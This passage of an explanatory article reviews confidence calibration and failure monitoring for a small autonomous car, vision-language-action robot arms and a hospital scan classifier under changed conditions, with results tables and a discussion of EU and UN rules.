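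These gains are empirical, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover them. The adjustment makes the classifier's predictions on altered copies of an image more consistent and more confident, so it can reduce labeling errors without making the probabilities more accurate.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, tested safety predictions for a Donkey Car driven around an indoor track about 20 metres long. The tests covered four conditions left out of the calibration data. The table shows the ECE, averaged over predictions from 5 to 50 frames ahead.

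| Condition | No correction | Temperature scaling | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.365 | 0.305 | 0.165 |
| Blur | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.098 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 0.251 | 0.194 | 0.076 |
| Delays and frozen images | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.116 |

The predictor's own confidence barely distinguished these conditions from normal driving, with an average AUROC of 0.54. A second network, trained to compress and reconstruct images from normal driving, reconstructed unfamiliar images less accurately. Its reconstruction error distinguished the new conditions from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.83.

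The new method uses this error to raise the temperature:

temperature = base temperature × exp(weight × anomaly score)

The anomaly score runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the base temperature and the weight are both 1, a confidence of 0.97 stays at 0.97 when the score is 0 and falls to 0.78 when the score is 1. The full method adds a second score based on the car's movements and control signals, and averages the predictions for each image and eight slightly altered copies of it. The averaging alone reduced the ECE to 0.162, and adding the reconstruction error lowered it to 0.116. The second score didn't improve calibration significantly.

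The remaining error, an average gap of more than 11 points, would be unacceptable in a system with a threshold of 0.99. Calibration also can't restore information that the predictor has lost. In the dark, the AUROC for telling safe from unsafe moments 50 frames ahead was 0.55, which is close to guessing. With better calibrated confidence, the car can detect that the predictor is unreliable in these conditions, but it still can't identify which moments will be safe.

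The warning may also come late. A steering fault doesn't change the camera image at first. Mao and colleagues found that reconstruction error detects such faults because the car drifts until its view becomes unfamiliar. By then, the car may already be leaving the track.

The method has no formal guarantee. It assumes that a given anomaly score means roughly the same chance of being safe whatever caused the anomaly. The researchers fitted its weights on artificial changes such as fog and pixelation, and the good results in the four new conditions support the assumption only indirectly. Tests of a small car on one indoor track are also weak evidence about vehicles on public roads, which face other traffic and far more varied conditions.

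### Robot arms that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions, such as "put the mushroom on the plate". *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that such a robot will complete its current task. It compares the model's internal activity with its activity during successful demonstrations, then uses labelled successes and failures to convert the result into a probability.

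In simulation, predicting the average success rate for every attempt gave an ECE of 0.017, lower than the new method's 0.062. But this constant prediction couldn't distinguish successes from failures, while the new method did so with an AUROC of 0.88. The new method also had a better Brier score, 0.068 against 0.094.

The researchers then used the confidence to decide when an expert system should briefly take over. Helping with 10% of attempts chosen this way raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while helping with a random 9% raised it to only 89.7%. The researchers chose the attempts after seeing each one in full, so a robot working in real time might gain less. When the expert helped with 30% of attempts, the success rate was 92.0%, lower than with 10%.

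Huang and colleagues also tested the method on altered tasks. One robot model's success rate fell from 78% to 50% on one collection of these tasks and to 34% on another, while its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed at about 0.03 on both. But they had recalibrated the confidence on labelled attempts from each new collection, so these results don't show that calibration carried over from the original tasks.

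The probabilities did less well on a physical robot arm. The robot folded a towel successfully in 24 of 48 attempts, and its confidence had a Brier score of 0.271, worse than the 0.250 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored. On the other two physical tasks, a constant equal to the success rate would also have done slightly better, although nobody would have known that rate in advance.

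In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute a failure score from a robot model's internal activity, in order to raise an alarm before the robot fails. An engineer sets a maximum rate of false alarms on successful attempts and a minimum share of failures to detect before they happen. The method tests possible alarm thresholds on labelled attempts and accepts one only if it can certify both targets with 90% confidence.

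The researchers ran 14 tests on simulated tasks. With a false-alarm limit of 20% and an early-detection target of 35%, they could certify a threshold in seven of the tests. In all seven, the monitor met both targets on new attempts at familiar tasks. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, they couldn't certify a threshold in any test. Failing to certify a threshold is useful because an engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough for the job.

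The guarantee no longer applied on unseen tasks. The new method met the false-alarm limit in five of the seven certified tests and the early-detection target in four. A standard conformal threshold, which always returns an answer, met the same false-alarm limit in three of the 14 tests. Its false-alarm rate on unseen tasks averaged 37%, almost twice the limit. The new method's success rate is higher partly because it refuses the harder cases.

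A guarantee on both rates also limits how often an alarm can be false. By Bayes' rule, if a share π of attempts fail, the probability that an alarm is correct is at least

(π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

In the simulated tests, about 58% of attempts failed. With a detection rate of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, at least 71% of alarms would be correct. But if a better robot failed on 10% of attempts, only 16% of alarms would be correct at the same rates. An operator who got five false alarms for every real one might soon stop responding to them.

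None of the four studies proved a guarantee for unseen conditions.

| Study | Formal guarantee | Evidence in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Bound on the average error of similar predictions, for data like the calibration data | Fewer unsafe images labelled safe |
| Mao and colleagues, 2026 | None | Lower ECE in four new conditions |
| Huang and colleagues | None | Low ECE after recalibration with new labels |
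| Podolinsky and colleagues | False-alarm and early-detection rates on familiar tasks | Depending on the target, false-alarm limits held in 40–86% of certified tests and early-detection targets in 57–90% |

### Safeguards that fail separately

A safeguard against wrong confidence needs a different source of information, such as a monitor that checks the input itself. In the hospital example, suppose the monitor flags 5% of scans from the old scanner and 80% of those from the new one, whether or not the classifier is right. If radiologists reviewed every flagged scan, then on the new scanner they would check another 720 of the 900 accepted scans and find about 130 of the 162 errors. On the old scanner, the monitor would add about 45 reviews per 1,000 scans, nearly all of them unnecessary.

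Using the monitor as an alarm for the whole scanner would take less work. A jump from 5% to 80% in the share of flagged scans shows that something has changed, and a labelled sample can show whether the change matters. An input monitor would still miss some failures, such as the one in the flu outbreak described earlier, where each patient looked ordinary and only the link between fever and flu had changed.

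Robots need monitors that check more than the appearance of a scene. In the main simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, 37% of failures involved acting on the wrong object, and the robot's movements can look normal in such cases. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) therefore tracks the objects in a scene and compares their movements and relative positions with those in expert demonstrations, without using the robot model's confidence.

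They measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. Their better version scored 0.68 and 0.64 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the strongest existing method. The monitor needs reliable tracking of separate, rigid objects, and the researchers excluded tasks with liquids or soft materials. They describe its false-alarm level as approximate. Rolland and colleagues also note that image-based monitors often raise false alarms when the lighting or background changes, which makes robots less efficient.

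Regularly labelling a random sample can reveal failures that no input monitor would detect. Suppose a radiologist labels 50 randomly chosen scans from those with a confidence of 0.97. On average, a calibrated classifier would get one or two wrong, while the one in the example would get nine wrong. If the hospital stops automatically accepting answers when the sample contains five or more errors, it has a 4% chance of missing the failure and less than a 2% chance of a false alarm.

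Repeating this check every week would take 2,600 labels a year and cause nearly one false alarm a year on average. Even then, if the hospital takes 1,000 scans a week and the fault begins just after a check, about 160 errors could occur before the next check.

If the hospital knows about a change in advance, it could cover this gap with a conservative default, sending every scan from a new scanner to a radiologist until the classifier has passed a check. For 1,000 scans, this saves 7,200 if the classifier is as overconfident as in the example, but wastes 6,300 if it is still calibrated. Keeping the default for all 1,000 scans is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such overconfidence is at least 47%. Ending it after the first 50 labels from scans on which the classifier is confident would avoid most of the waste.

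Current rules include some of these ideas. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use (Article 15) and to design them so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies and unexpected performance (Article 14). UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to detect when it must return control to the driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, to carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk.

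Neither text sets a limit on calibration error. A declared accuracy of 93% could be true for the old scanner but might not hold for the new one. A car that relied only on its own confidence to recognise its limits could fail to request a handover when one was needed. More frequent handovers are also risky, because a driver may need several seconds to take control and an unexpected stop can endanger the traffic behind.
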